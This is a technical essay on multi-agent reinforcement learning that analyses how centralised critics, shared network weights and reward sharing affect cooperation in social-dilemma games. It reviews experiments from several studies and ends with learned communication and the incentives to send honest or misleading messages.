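Most policy-gradient implementations combine estimates that bootstrap after different numbers of steps. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, gives the estimate that uses n observed rewards a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. A reward that arrives k steps after the action is an observed reward in every estimate with n greater than k, and the weights of these estimates add up to λᵏ. In the remaining estimates, with total weight 1 − λᵏ, it appears only through the critic's average. The policy update therefore counts a later reward as follows:

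- agent 1's own reward after k steps: γᵏ (1 + λᵏ) / 2
- agent 2's reward after k steps: γᵏ (1 − λᵏ) / 2

Now suppose an action gives agent 1 a reward of 1 immediately and costs agent 2 an amount h after k steps. The update values the action at

1 − (h/2) γᵏ (1 − λᵏ)

A critic that could identify the agents would value the action at 1, however large the harm. The table uses the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. The last column shows how large the harm must be for the action's value to fall below zero.

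| Delay k | Value when h = 3 | Harm needed to outweigh the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 40.4 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| 35 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 5.5 |

At a delay of one step, averaging has little effect because most of the estimate comes from observed rewards. At 20 steps, it removes almost four fifths of the action's apparent value. The effect is strongest at about 35 steps, then weakens as discounting shrinks the harm. With h = 3, the value stays positive at every delay, so averaging weakens the incentive to take the harmful action but never reverses it. Training on the sum of the rewards would reverse it, giving values of −1.97 at one step and −1.45 at 20.

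Lower values of λ make the effect stronger because the agents rely more on the critic. At λ = 0 and a delay of one step, the value is −0.49, so the same agents would learn to avoid the action. At λ = 1, the estimate contains only observed rewards, and the critic is only a baseline that doesn't change the expected gradient. The effect then disappears, as long as the rewards run to the end of the game. If the code cuts a long game into segments and uses the critic at each cut, some averaging remains.

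Giving the critic the agent's index also removes the effect, because the critic can then learn V₁ and V₂ separately. Always listing the agent under evaluation first in the state description would do the same. So whether averaging occurs may depend on how the programmer arranged the critic's inputs, which a paper could easily leave out.

The calculation resembles reward exchange, except that the share an agent effectively keeps depends on the delay. For a reward k steps away, the share is (1 + λᵏ)/2, which is 97.5 per cent at one step, 68 per cent at 20 steps, and close to half in the distant future. Averaging therefore makes an agent undervalue its own later rewards. It might give up on a slow project that would benefit only itself, even if the project harmed nobody.

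The effect could matter only if the harm arrives after the action, because the formula gives a value of 1 when k = 0. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the partner's loss comes immediately, so an averaging critic would leave both agents defecting. The state must also reveal the coming harm, or the critic cannot predict it. Commons Harvest is a better candidate, since picking the last apples in a patch visibly reduces what everyone can harvest later. In Clean Up, averaging could give an agent partial credit for apples that grow after it cleans and that others pick.

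With N agents, each agent's later rewards have a weight of 1/N in the critic's average. If an action makes one agent lose h, the average falls by h/N, which soon becomes negligible as the group grows. But if one agent's action makes each of the others lose h, the average falls by h(N − 1)/N, which approaches h as the group grows.

*Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (2024) describes methods in which agents merge their individual value functions towards a consensus, so that individual goals align better with collective ones. An averaging critic would have a similar effect, even if its designers didn't intend it.

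### The public goods experiment

*MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic that appears to have the necessary form. Its 40,000 agents occupy a 200 by 200 grid, and each belongs to five overlapping groups of five. A cooperator contributes 1 to each of its groups' pots. Each pot is multiplied by r and divided equally among the group's members. The agents share policy weights but receive individual payoffs. A single critic takes the whole grid as input, without the agent's identity, and outputs one value.

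An agent that contributes gives up 5 in total and gets r back from its own contributions, so contributing changes its payoff by r − 5. Between r = 1 and r = 5, the group gains from each contribution but the contributor loses. Yang and colleagues ran MAPPO 50 times at each value of r they tested. Every run ended in full defection below r = 5 and full cooperation above it, so the centralised critic did not shift the threshold at which self-interested agents would start to cooperate. At r = 5, where contributing doesn't change an agent's payoff, cooperation averaged 42.5 per cent.

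The experiment shows that a critic can observe an entire population without producing cooperation where cooperating lowers an agent's own reward. It does not refute the averaging derivation, because the other group members receive their share in the same step as the contribution, when k = 0 and the critic's average has no effect. Each agent also makes up only 1/40,000 of that average.

Yang and colleagues report that results varied less between runs with MAPPO than with its independent-learner counterpart, PPO, and they credit the centralised critic. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the noise in individual updates and assumes accurate critics. A critic that learns faster could still make the final results more consistent.

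Some MAPPO agents did cooperate below r = 5 when Yang and colleagues increased a bonus for random action choices. They suggest that the extra exploration gives the critic more examples of cooperation and helps the policy move away from defection. A simpler possibility is that the bonus kept the policy partly random, so the agents sometimes cooperated by chance.

MAPPO-LCR, the paper's main method, moved the switch to about r = 4.4 by changing the reward. It gives each agent a bonus of 0.75 for every cooperator in its group, including itself. Contributing therefore earns an agent an extra 0.75, which would make it worthwhile above r = 4.25. This bonus can explain most of the shift without any contribution from the critic's architecture.

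An experiment to isolate the averaging effect would need to compare a shared critic with and without the agent's index in a game with delayed harm, keeping everything else the same, including the individual rewards and the policies' inputs. The derivation predicts less harmful behaviour without the index at λ = 0.95, a larger difference at lower values of λ, and no difference when the agents learn from complete returns.

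## Experiments that vary architecture and reward separately

Separating the effect of shared weights from that of a common reward requires four groups of agents. Two groups learn from individual rewards and two from a common reward, and in each pair one group shares weights and the other has separate weights. Comparing the two individually rewarded groups tests for implicit prosociality, and comparing individual with common reward shows how much pooling rewards adds to cooperation.

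SocialJax makes all four groups easy to train, because its code has one setting for sharing weights and another for sharing rewards. Guo and colleagues trained agents with PPO, the policy-gradient method on which MAPPO builds, in nine games. Three are familiar: Coins, Clean Up and Commons Harvest in an open field. The other six are:

- **Harvest: Closed and Harvest: Partnership.** The apples grow in rooms that agents can defend with a beam. One agent can guard a room in Closed, but each room in Partnership has two entrances and needs two guards.
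- **Coop Mining.** Iron ore gives 1 point to a lone miner. Gold gives 8 points to each miner, but only if two to four agents mine it within three steps.
- **Mushrooms.** A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2 points divided among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 points divided among everyone except the eater.
- **Gift Refinement.** A token triples when one agent gives it to another, and this can happen twice. The giver benefits only if somebody gives tokens back.
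- **Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena.** Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" resources, then play a prisoner's dilemma with the mixture they hold.

The table gives the mean return in each game. The three middle columns are for reward exchange, and the number at the top of each is how much an agent gains from a point earned by one co-player, compared with a point it earns itself. Individual reward is 0 on this scale and common reward is 1. Bold marks the lowest level of exchange that reached at least 95 per cent of the best return.

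| Game | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | **162** | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | **420** |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | **323** | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | **328** | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | **1,780** | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | **727** | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | **415** | 410 | 398 |
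| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | **505** |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | **260** | 226 | 227 |

Agents with a common reward did better than individually rewarded agents in every game, by a factor of more than six in Harvest: Open.

### Did sharing the weights matter?

Guo and colleagues state that agents with shared and separate weights showed "essentially identical convergence behavior". This would fit the earlier analysis, in which standard parameter sharing follows the own-action gradient and so leaves the incentive to defect in place. However, the training curves they cite are captioned as a comparison of common and individual reward, with no mention of sharing. Another plot compares shared and separate weights, but only on training time, which was almost the same. The statement may well be correct, but readers can't check it from the published curves.

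The paper also doesn't specify whether the agents in the returns table shared weights. They probably did, since the published settings for Clean Up have sharing switched on. In the main training curves, the PPO agents shared weights under both rewards, according to their caption, and agents with a common reward again usually earned more. Shared weights therefore did not remove the need for a common reward.

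The evidence for separate weights comes from *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), another study by some of the same researchers. Each PPO agent had its own network so that agents could learn different behaviour. Individually rewarded agents failed to reach cooperative outcomes in either Commons Harvest or Clean Up, while agents with a common reward succeeded in both.

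Together, the two studies cover all four groups. Individually rewarded agents did badly with either architecture, and pooling the rewards helped in both cases. But the studies used different versions of the games, different networks and different training schedules, so subtracting one study's returns from the other's would not reliably estimate the effect of sharing. These differences could easily hide a small effect in either direction.

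### How much pooling the games needed

The reward-exchange results show roughly how strong the conflict was in each game. In Coins, the payoffs explain most of the pattern. When an agent takes its partner's coin, it gains 1 point and the partner loses 2, so with an exchange ratio of ρ the agent values taking the coin at 1 − 2ρ. If it leaves the coin and the partner collects it, the partner gains 1 point, which the agent values at ρ. Ignoring the time it takes to reach a coin, leaving it is better when ρ is above 1/3.

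This threshold lies between the ratios at which the return was 93 and 162. At 0.25, an agent still gains from taking the coin, but only 0.25 points instead of 1. A longer walk could easily outweigh such a small gain, which may be why the return had already more than doubled.

Gift Refinement and Harvest: Open needed a fully common reward, while Coop Mining needed the least reward pooling. Guo and colleagues suggest that free-riding is especially tempting in Gift Refinement, and that restraint is harder in an open field than in separate rooms. Guarding, mining and cleaning are also not equally hard to learn, so the ratios reflect learning difficulty as well as the conflict.

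In Clean Up, agents did best at a ratio of 0.5, where the return was almost twice as high as under a common reward. A common reward removes the conflict, but it makes each agent's own contribution harder to detect. If the seven agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the six co-players account for 86 per cent of the variance in an agent's training signal under a common reward, and 60 per cent at a ratio of 0.5. Guo and colleagues offer the same explanation qualitatively, but they didn't test it separately. The return at 0.5 varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 340.

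The return of zero for individually rewarded agents in Clean Up probably overstates how much their interests conflict. Willis and colleagues began training from a policy that could already clean and pick apples. In a recording of their individually rewarded agents, three cleaned the river at the start, left once apples appeared, and returned only when the apples stopped growing. Selfish agents have some reason to clean if no apples will grow otherwise. In SocialJax, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so untrained agents may never have cleaned for long enough to discover the benefit. If so, an architecture that made exploration easier could raise the return from zero without making the agents less selfish.

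Guo and colleagues also changed the reward in a different way, with a method called social value orientation. It gives each agent a target angle between its own reward and the average reward of the others, and subtracts a penalty when the actual angle differs from the target:

U_i = r_i − w · | θ_target − arctan( r̄_others / r_i ) |

At 90 degrees, an agent avoids the penalty when the others earn reward and it earns none. The return in Clean Up rose from almost zero at 0 degrees to 51 at 45 degrees and 1,411 at 90 degrees. In Harvest: Open, the return stayed below 80 for angles up to 45 degrees and reached 255 at 90 degrees.

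At an angle of 0 degrees, which the paper labels "individualistic", the penalty makes an agent worse off when the others earn anything, so this setting differs from plain individual reward. The penalty may explain why agents at 0 degrees earned only 6 in Mushrooms, compared with 232 for agents that learned only from their own rewards.

### The self-interest level

Willis and colleagues quantify this kind of comparison with a game's self-interest level, s*, which is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep under reward exchange while still preferring to cooperate. For a social dilemma with n agents, the lowest possible value is 1/n, at which all agents have a common reward.

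A public goods game gives a simple example. Each of n agents can contribute 1 point, which the game multiplies by k and divides equally. A contributor pays 1 and gets k/n back, and everyone else also gets k/n. If agents keep a share s of their rewards, contributing changes an agent's final payoff by

s(k/n − 1) + (1 − s)(k/n) = k/n − s

Contributing is worthwhile when s, the share of its own reward that an agent keeps, is below k/n, where k is the multiplier and n is the number of agents. With five agents and a multiplier of 2.5, agents must give away more than half of what they earn for contributing to be worthwhile. The threshold of 0.6 found earlier for the prisoner's dilemma is that game's self-interest level.

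Commons Harvest and Clean Up are too complicated for such a calculation, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training. They first trained one agent alone, then added others until the game had its full number of players, with each agent learning from its own reward. They then lowered s in steps and looked for the point where the group's total reward was no longer significantly below the best they had measured. This is a demanding test because the agents have to unlearn selfish behaviour.

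The results below are from runs near the threshold with seven agents and five random seeds. The totals aren't comparable with SocialJax's, partly because these games lasted 2,000 steps instead of 1,000.

| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The Clean Up estimate depends on the choice of 0.1 as the significance threshold. The total at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, so 0.29 would have counted as good enough under the more usual threshold of 0.05.

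The Clean Up figure agrees closely with SocialJax. An agent that keeps a quarter of its reward gives each of six co-players an eighth, so the ratio of each co-player's share to its own is 0.5. The two studies disagree on Commons Harvest. A share of 0.29 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.4, but SocialJax agents in the open version earned only two thirds of the common-reward return even at 0.5. The studies use different layouts and different rules for choosing a threshold, and Willis and colleagues also trained their agents in stages. The self-interest level therefore isn't fixed across studies of Commons Harvest.

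In the first stage of training, individually rewarded agents with separate weights played Commons Harvest. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs, but groups of five to seven picked them all. An agent that overharvests gets all of the immediate reward but bears only part of the later loss, and that part shrinks as the group grows. The networks were the same with four agents as with five, so researchers who changed the number of agents along with the architecture could mistake the effect of group size for an effect of sharing.

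Willis and colleagues also found that Externality Mushrooms looks like a social dilemma but isn't one. The game has much the same colours and rewards as the mushroom game in SocialJax, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms earns less at first but later shares in the points when others eat the additional ones, so green is the better choice even for a selfish agent. PPO agents trained directly with five players didn't discover this and ate mostly red mushrooms, while agents that started alone and were gradually joined by partners learned to eat green ones. Reward exchange gave no improvement.

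If a shared network or a better critic had helped agents learn this sooner, the result would have looked like implicit prosociality, even though the agents had only become better at pursuing their own rewards. SocialJax has different regrowth rules, but part of the improvement from 232 to 398 there could have the same cause.

The names of games don't reliably indicate the kind of conflict in them either. Guo and colleagues compare Coop Mining to the stag hunt, where players defect out of fear, and Mushrooms to chicken, where they defect out of greed. But the payoffs they measured show fear in Mushrooms and mainly greed in Coop Mining.

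### MAPPO and VDN

Testing the claim that MAPPO's centralised critic encourages prosocial behaviour requires a comparison in which rewards stay individual, which Guo and colleagues don't report. Their published MAPPO settings for Clean Up have shared rewards switched on, with a note that users can switch them off. They don't list the settings for the other eight games. In Clean Up, at least, comparing MAPPO with individually rewarded PPO agents therefore changes the reward as well as the critic.

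MAPPO's and VDN's returns appear only as curves, but the paper gives numbers for how the agents behaved:

| Game and behaviour counted | PPO, individual reward | PPO, common reward | MAPPO | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: own-colour coins taken | 100.8 | 164.1 | 126.2 | 15.1 |
| Harvest: Open: apples left | 0.9 | 23.7 | 18.5 | 21.4 |
| Harvest: Closed: apples left | 1.7 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 22.5 |
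| Harvest: Partnership: apples left | 1.4 | 17.8 | 15.6 | 27.3 |
| Clean Up: water tiles cleaned | 9.3 | 109.5 | 134.0 | 13.7 |
| Coop Mining: gold mined | 298.2 | 521.6 | 571.3 | 285.2 |
| Mushrooms: blue ones eaten | 4.1 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 10.0 |
| Gift Refinement: tokens received | 0.03 | 28.4 | 20.2 | 0.01 |
| Arena: "cooperate" resources | 58.7 | 73.7 | 119.6 | 78.5 |

In Clean Up, MAPPO agents cleaned 134 tiles and individually rewarded PPO agents cleaned 9. But PPO agents with a common reward and no centralised critic cleaned 110, so most of the difference doesn't depend on the critic.

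Even the remaining difference of 24 tiles might not come from the critic. PPO was set to collect 256,000 steps for each update (1,000 from each of 256 parallel games), while MAPPO was set to collect 400 (100 from each of four). MAPPO also used twice the learning rate. Guo and colleagues attribute MAPPO's less stable training to the difficulty of learning from every agent's observations, but such small batches could also cause instability.

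VDN trains agents to maximise the sum of their values, so in principle they had no conflict of interest. They still cleaned only 14 tiles and exchanged almost no gifts. Pooling the rewards makes cooperation worthwhile, but the agents also have to learn how to cooperate. The researchers attribute the poor results to VDN's assumption that the team's value is a plain sum of individual values. VDN also learns action values instead of a policy, so the comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of that assumption.

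The paper reports that VDN outperformed individually rewarded PPO in Coins, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its results. Each own-colour coin adds 1 point and each coin taken from the partner subtracts 1 overall, so the VDN agents, which took only 15 own-colour coins, could earn at most 15. Individually rewarded PPO agents earned 39.

### When some agents must cooperate

Shared weights may matter more when the agents aren't all trained in the same way. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) forced some agents to follow a rule and examined whether the others changed too. They compared separate networks, a shared critic with separate policies, and a shared critic with a shared policy. Each result is an average over five seeds.

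The rule takes the form of a shield, which adjusts an agent's action probabilities before it acts. If π(a | s) is the original probability of action a, the shielded probability is

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / Σ π(b | s) · P(safe | s, b)

"Safe" here just means that the action complies with the rule. If cooperating always complies and defecting never does, the agent always cooperates.

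Without shields, none of the designs produced cooperation in a grid version of the stag hunt. Agents could harvest plants for 2 points each or hunt a stag for 10 points each, but an agent that attacked a stag alone lost 2 points. All three kinds of agents mostly harvested plants. Agents with a shared policy and critic did worst, earning very low rewards in groups of two to five.

Sharing weights was not expected to help here, because it doesn't lower the probability at which hunting becomes worthwhile. Chatterji and Acar don't explain why it made things worse. Agents with identical policies may have tended to go after the same plants, which would matter more in larger groups because the number of plants stayed the same. A shared critic alone didn't lead the agents to hunt either, whether or not it averaged their returns as derived earlier.

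Agents did much better with a shield, a hand-written rule that made them approach the stag, wait for a partner and attack together. In the two-agent game with separate networks, the average reward per agent rose from 14 to 387. The rule supplied the cooperative strategy, so the result doesn't show that the agents could have discovered it themselves.

### How cooperation spreads through shared weights

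The more informative experiments applied the shield to only some of the five agents. In the stag hunt, the group caught more stags as more agents had shields, and agents with a shared policy improved the most. With just two shielded agents, the shared-policy design clearly outperformed the others. Part of the improvement doesn't depend on shared weights, because hunting becomes safer once some partners always hunt, even for an agent that maximizes only its own reward. But agents with separate policies had the same incentive, so it can't explain the additional improvement with a shared policy.

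A public goods game removes that incentive. Its multiplier on the five agents' contributions varies around an average μ. When μ is between 1 and 5, contributing raises the group's total payoff on average but lowers the contributor's own. The shielded agents always contributed. Cooperation rose with the number of shielded agents, and the increase was at least as large with a shared policy as with the other designs.

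At μ = 0.5, a contribution of 1 returns only 0.1 to each agent, so the contributor loses 0.9 and the group's total reward falls by 0.5. Agents with a shared policy still contributed the most. Chatterji and Acar describe this as prosocial behaviour that reduces the agents' own rewards. But the contributions also made the group worse off, so the result is better evidence that shared weights spread whatever behaviour the shield enforces.

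The mechanism is a conflict between updates to the same weights. Training adds a penalty that pushes a shielded agent's network to comply with the shield's rule. When unshielded agents use the same network, the penalty changes their behaviour too. The observations described for the public goods game do not indicate whether an agent has a shield.

A simplified model makes this concrete. Suppose five agents share a policy that contributes with probability p, and k of them have shields. Each agent has 1 point and the multiplier is f. An unshielded agent loses 1 − f/5 by contributing, so its own-action gradient pushes p down by that amount. Suppose each shielded agent adds a penalty of −log p, which pushes p up by 1/p. The total push is

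k/p − (5 − k)(1 − f/5)

Training settles where this is zero, or at p = 1 if it stays positive:

| Shielded agents | Shared p when f = 2.5 | Shared p when f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 1 |

With separate policies, every unshielded agent would settle at zero. The exact numbers depend on the weight of the penalty and on how the algorithm scales rewards, so they aren't predictions for the experiment. But they show how two constrained agents can make three others act against their own rewards.

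The published account of this mechanism has a gap. Chatterji and Acar define the penalty using the probabilities after shielding. If the shield always forces cooperation, the probability of cooperating after shielding is 1 whatever the weights are, so the penalty and log π⁺ for the chosen action both have zero gradient. The penalty can push the shared policy towards cooperation only if the code applies it to the probabilities before shielding, as the model above does. The paper states that shielded agents do provide a learning signal, so the code probably does this.

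Defection should spread in the same way, though Chatterji and Acar did not test this. A shield that forced some agents to defect would add a penalty of −log(1 − p) and push the shared policy towards defection. In a dilemma, the unshielded agents' own rewards already push in that direction. One forced defector could reduce cooperation even when contributing raises an agent's own reward. With f = 7.5, each of the four unshielded agents gains 0.5 by contributing, but in the model a single defecting shield would hold the shared probability of contributing at 0.5 instead of letting it reach 1.

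This kind of influence requires the shielded agents to contribute to training. An outside agent that always cooperates would change what its partners observe and earn, but it couldn't directly change their weights. An input identifying the shielded agents would let the network treat them differently from the others, as an agent index does in other games.

### Failing to cooperate without a temptation

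Agents can also fail to help one another when they lose nothing by helping. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards) describes a small game in which two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets 0.5 points for opening its own door, and both get another 1 point once both doors are open. The first agent to open its door therefore has to drop the key so the other can use it.

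Each agent sees only its own cell and the eight around it. An agent that finds the key on the floor can't tell whether its partner dropped it or nobody has picked it up yet, so Malenfant and Richards call dropping the key a "hidden gift". They describe the game as fully cooperative. Each agent receives a separate reward for opening its own door, but after that it loses nothing by dropping the key and can gain a point, so the game isn't a social dilemma.

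The experiment compared nine algorithms: VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAPPO, independent PPO, COMA, MAVEN, SAF and a plain actor-critic policy gradient. Every policy had a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Each algorithm had ten runs of 10,000 episodes, with 32 copies of the game running in parallel. All nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random.

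Agents trained with MAPPO, independent PPO and SAF learned to open their own doors but rarely passed on the key. Someone who knew only the results might have thought MAPPO's agents were selfish. Agents trained with VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and COMA did badly even at opening their own doors. Those trained with the three value-mixing methods, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, eventually stopped dropping the key altogether. A random agent sometimes drops the key by accident, so training had removed a useful behaviour.

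Malenfant and Richards next told agents from four of the algorithms whether their door was open and whether they had the key, but none did better than random. The researchers then added each agent's own last action to its observation, so that it could use its recurrent memory to keep track of having dropped the key before the shared reward arrived. This let the plain policy-gradient agents succeed far more often than random agents, but agents trained with MAPPO, QMIX and COMA still failed.

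The plain policy-gradient agents remained unreliable, so the researchers added a correction to the agents' update. An agent's expected shared reward depends on its partner's policy, which keeps changing during training. The correction adds another gradient for the shared part of the reward and scales it according to how certain the policy's final action is. One version uses the partner's policy, and another, called self-correction, uses only the agent's own. Over 26,000 episodes, agents trained with self-correction had the least variable success rate.

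Agents trained with two forms of LOLA, a method in which an agent takes into account how its partner will learn, reached success rates similar to those of agents using self-correction but were less stable. Self-correction does not need access to the partner's policy, but it requires knowing which part of the reward is shared. Reversing the sign of the correction made agents compete for the key and open both doors less often. The correction therefore changes what agents learn to pursue, as well as reducing noise.

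Changing the rewards while keeping the plain policy-gradient algorithm and the action history gave these results:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Own door only | Agents stopped opening both doors |
| Shared reward only | Agents opened both doors much less often than with the original rewards |
| Extra point for dropping the key after use | Agents learned sooner but still had difficulty |
| Penalty for holding the key after use | Agents tended to avoid the key altogether |

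A purely common reward did worse than a mixture, as in Clean Up. The reward for an agent's own door helps it learn the first half of the task. Without it, the agent would have to discover the entire sequence before receiving any reward.

The successes and failures don't correspond neatly to differences in network design. The plain policy-gradient agents shared a policy network but had separate critics, even though the paper calls them decentralised. MAPPO and COMA shared both networks, and independent PPO shared neither. COMA is the closest comparison to the plain policy-gradient agents, because its policy network had the same layers and learning rate. But it also used a different advantage formula and an experience buffer ten times as large, so its failure can't be attributed to sharing the critic.

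## Communication channels

In the key game, an agent that had dropped the key could not tell its partner. A message channel would solve that problem, because the agent would have nothing to gain from lying and its partner could easily believe it. In a social dilemma, however, an agent may promise to cooperate and then defect.

Game theorists analyse such promises by adding a round of messages to an existing game. In the cheap-talk extension defined in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), each agent first learns any private information it has, then sends a message that everyone sees. The agents then play the original game for the original payoffs, so a message can matter only by changing what an agent does.

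Letting agents send messages never removes an equilibrium of the original game. Listeners have no reason to pay attention to messages that don't depend on what the sender knows, and senders have no reason to send informative messages if listeners ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Agents that leave a channel unused after training may therefore be responding optimally to each other, in which case a wider channel would not help.

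### Promises before a one-round game

When two agents exchange messages before playing the prisoner's dilemma, each agent's probability of cooperating can depend on the messages. After a particular exchange, such as two promises to cooperate, A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q. A's own-action gradient is then −1 − q, as it was without a channel. This gradient is negative after every exchange, so training lowers cooperation after all of them.

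Promises might still work for a while. A gains when B cooperates, so A learns to send whichever message makes B most likely to cooperate. But A has no more reason to keep a promise than it had to cooperate without one, and B soon learns to defect after that message too.

Communication can help more in the stag hunt, where agents get 4 each for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting it alone and 3 for taking a hare. If an agent announces "stag" and expects its partner to believe the message, it does best by hunting stag. The agents could agree to hunt stag whenever both have announced it and take hares otherwise, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement.

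Whether a listener should believe the announcement depends on the payoffs. A hunter who plans to take a hare gets 3 whatever its partner does, so it has no motive to lie. If a hare were worth 3.5 when the partner hunted stag, the hunter would gain half a point by falsely announcing "stag". *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines the stag hunt to include this incentive.

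Agents that learn from scratch may never discover the agreement, even if they have no motive to lie. The stag hunt's 0.75 threshold applies separately after each exchange of messages, and an untrained network's probability of hunting stag often starts below the threshold after every exchange. The channel helps only if chance, or a meaning the agents already share, raises that probability above 0.75 after at least one exchange.

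In the game of chicken, communication can keep the drivers from crashing but cannot make both yield. Garrido-Merchán gives a version in which the drivers' total payoff is 12 if both yield and 9.33 at the equilibrium where each chooses at random. A mediator that picks an outcome at random and tells each driver only its own move can raise the total to 10.5 without giving either driver a reason to disobey. A designer would have to change the rewards to get closer to 12.

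### How much a sender will reveal

Agents can also use messages to share private information. In Garrido-Merchán's simplest example, a sender knows which of two equally likely states is true, and a receiver must name it. If both earn 1 for a correct answer, a two-symbol channel raises each agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when the interests of a sender and a receiver partly diverge. In their best-known example, the sender knows a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver hears a message from the sender and picks a number y. The receiver loses (y − θ)², so it wants y to equal θ. The sender loses (y − θ − b)², so it wants y to exceed θ by the bias b.

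If the receiver took exact reports literally, the sender would always add b, so exact reports cannot work, but vague ones can. With b = 0.1, suppose the sender says "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it. The receiver then picks the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 wants the receiver to pick 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Senders below 0.3 prefer "low" and senders above it prefer "high", so none of them gains by lying.

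The maximum number of distinct messages, N, is the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The ranges these messages cover determine the values in the last column below.

| Bias b | Most messages with distinct meanings | Receiver's lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

Communication becomes coarser as the conflict grows and stops at a bias of 0.25. Once the channel has enough symbols, adding more makes no difference. But the theorem assumes that the sender chooses messages to serve its own payoff, and a designer can train the sender differently.

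### Two ways to train a message

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced two training methods. One of these, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats sending a message as another action. Each agent's network estimates the value of every physical action and every message. The agent usually picks the highest-valued action and the highest-valued message, then updates both sets of estimates from the reward that follows. A sender therefore learns to prefer messages that raise its own reward.

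In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the sender outputs a real number during training. The training code adds random noise, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and feeds it into the receiver's network. The gradient of the receiver's training error then passes back through the channel to the sender and indicates how the sender's output should change to reduce that error. After training, the code turns positive outputs into 1 and the rest into 0, so the agents can use a channel that carries only bits.

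If each agent has its own reward, the outputs learn from these signals:

```
RIAL:  sender's messages       ← sender's own reward
DIAL:  sender's messages       ← receiver's training error
both:  sender's other actions  ← sender's own reward
```

Foerster and colleagues tested only fully cooperative tasks, where the choice between RIAL and DIAL affects how fast the agents learn but not the goal they are trained toward. Under RIAL, a useful message brings no reward until the receiver interprets it correctly, so the sender may stop using it too early. DIAL uses a gradient to adjust the message directly in the direction that would have helped. When agents have individual rewards, however, the two methods train the sender toward different goals.

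### A sender that gains from wrong guesses

Suppose the sender sees a bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and sends a one-bit message. The receiver guesses the bit. The receiver earns 1 if the guess is right and the sender earns 1 if it is wrong.

Let s measure how far the message depends on the bit: the probability of sending 1 when the bit is 1, minus the probability of sending 1 when the bit is 0. Let t measure how far the guess depends on the message in the same way. An honest sender has s = 1, a consistent liar has s = −1, and a receiver that takes messages literally has t = 1. The expected rewards are

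- receiver: ½ + ½st
- sender: ½ − ½st

Under reinforced training, each agent follows its own update rule. If the receiver trusts the messages, the sender learns to lie. Once the sender mostly lies, the receiver learns to reverse the messages, and then the sender gains by telling the truth. The only equilibrium is babbling, with s = t = 0, but training may not settle there. Garrido-Merchán works through a game with gradients twice as large but otherwise the same, starting with s and t at 0.5 and using a step size of 0.1. Over fifty steps, the learners circle the equilibrium and their distance from it grows from 0.71 to 0.91.

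With a differentiable channel, the receiver's interest trains both sides. If each follows the gradient of ½ + ½st from the same starting point and with the same step size, s and t rise together and reach 1 in fifteen steps. The receiver is then always right, and the sender earns nothing, though it could earn 0.5 by sending the same symbol every time. (If s and t had both started below zero, the agents would have learned a reversed code that works just as well.)

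DIAL as published reduces the receiver's prediction error rather than maximising its reward directly, but the two goals agree here. If the sender errs equally often on both bits, the receiver's best prediction of whether a guess will be right has an average squared error of (1 − s²)/4, which is zero only when the message reveals the bit.

This example contradicts Garrido-Merchán's claim that an informative protocol that is not an equilibrium "will not survive training, whatever the architecture". The claim holds when the sender's own reward trains its messages. A differentiable channel can sustain a protocol that lowers the sender's reward, because that reward is not used to train the message output.

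The channel trains only an agent's messages to benefit others. In the prisoner's dilemma, B's gradient would teach A to tell B what A is about to do, but A would still learn whether to cooperate or defect from its own payoff. Both agents would probably defect and truthfully say so beforehand. Helpful messages could even make a dilemma worse. In Commons Harvest, an agent that learned to report where apples remain would help the others strip the last patches.

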